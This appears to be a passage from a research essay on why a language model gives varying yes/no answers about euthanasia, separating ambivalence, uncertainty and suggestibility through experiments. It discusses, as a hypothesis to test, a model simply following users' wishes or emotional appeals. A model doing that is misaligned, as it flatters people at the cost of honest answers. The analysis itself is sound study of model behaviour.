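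Internal evidence also can't explain every flip. If a model has to reply with a single token, its activity before the reply is practically the same in every fresh conversation with the same prompt, and only the random draw differs. Internal evidence can then help explain why p is 0.5, but not why one reply was yes and the next was no. If the model reasons first, its activity varies between conversations, and researchers can check whether a stronger suffering pattern during the reasoning makes a yes more likely.

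### Which explanations remain hard to separate?

Absence and indifference are hard to separate when a model has no view on euthanasia but cares about the improvement the researcher adds. Uncertainty and ambivalence overlap when the model is unsure how much weight suffering deserves, because no fact about patients or laws would settle that. Even when there are clear signs of two competing values, they may not belong to one respondent. Finding out depends partly on comparing how much answers vary within conversations with how much they vary between them.

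Ambivalence and suggestibility are the hardest explanations to tell apart. An ambivalent model is close to evenly split, so a slight hint can change its answer. An answer that follows the user's wishes therefore doesn't rule out competing values.

One useful test pairs a reason with the conclusion it argues against, for example by telling the model that these patients are in unbearable pain and that it should therefore say no. A purely suggestible model should follow the instruction, while an ambivalent model should resist it more than it would a bare request to say no. Comparing answers given with and without reasoning may also help. Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the influence of users' wishes and emotional appeals on all three sets of questions, though it strengthened the influence of examples on two of them. If reasoning removed the effect of the user's wishes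 but not the effect of the patient's pain, ambivalence would be the better explanation.

A sceptic could still say that the model has only learned that people who mention pain usually go on to support euthanasia. If pain had the same effect on its answers about life support, its hospice rules and its choices between laws, even when the user wanted the opposite, then on a dispositional account the model would value the relief of suffering. The sceptic would have to explain what else a value requires.
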